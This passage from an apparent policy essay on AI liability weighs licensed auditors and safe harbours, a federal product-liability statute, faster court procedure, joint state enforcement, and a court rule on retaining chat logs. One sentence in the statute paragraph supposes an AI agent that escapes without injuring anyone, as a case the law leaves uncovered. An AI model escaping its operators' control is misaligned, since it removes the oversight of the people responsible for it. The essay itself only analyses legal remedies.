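Wilf-Townsend's suggested alternatives to relying on courts include clear safe harbours and independent auditors, which a legislature could combine. A state would license auditors to test a developer's models and procedures against a published standard, and a developer that passed would gain some protection from liability. SB 813, a Californian bill from 2025, proposed such a scheme.

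Such a scheme would mainly improve predictability. In the economic model, a safe harbour at $6.9 million leads the developer to spend exactly that, whether the courts' own standard is clear or vague. But if auditors pass a developer that spends half as much, it will spend only that, and the chance of harm will double to 25 per cent. Auditors that developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. A legislature could instead presume that an audited developer took reasonable care and let victims prove otherwise. That would keep more pressure on the developer but provide less certainty. Neither version fixes the penalties for developers that fail the audit.

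A federal product-liability statute would address the disagreement over whether a chatbot is a product. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed one, the AI LEAD Act, in 2025. Its standards are open-ended, as R Street complains, but so are those in the state laws that developers already face. Its effect on consistency would depend on whether it displaced those laws. If states could add stricter duties, it would set a national minimum, but requirements above that minimum would still vary by state. Juries would still decide causation and damages, and such a statute would do little about an AI agent that escapes but injures nobody.

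Faster procedure would help with delay. Judges can already decide a legal question before the parties have exchanged all their evidence, or allow an early appeal. A federal judge who is unsure about state law can usually ask that state's supreme court. If Judge Conway had allowed an early appeal in *Garcia*, a higher court could have considered whether a chatbot is a product before the companies settled. But when a judge rules early, the judge sees fewer facts and the public learns less from discovery, so faster procedure would make the problem of unrepresentative cases somewhat worse.

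Enforcers could also act together, agree on one set of demands and count each harm once. If Arizona and Florida had filed a joint complaint, they would have had to decide whether they wanted more age checks or less data about children. But enforcers value their independence. State attorneys general lobbied for the right to keep their antitrust suits in the courts they had chosen, and Congress granted it in 2022. British and Australian regulators investigated Clearview AI together but reached separate decisions with different remedies. Joint settlements also keep courts from testing the states' legal theories.

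Cooperation among enforcers wouldn't have prevented the conflict over ChatGPT's logs, because the publishers are private plaintiffs with no duty to consult Europe's privacy authorities. A court rule might have prevented it, if it required judges to consider an anonymised sample and hear from a foreign regulator before ordering a company to keep chats that its users have deleted.
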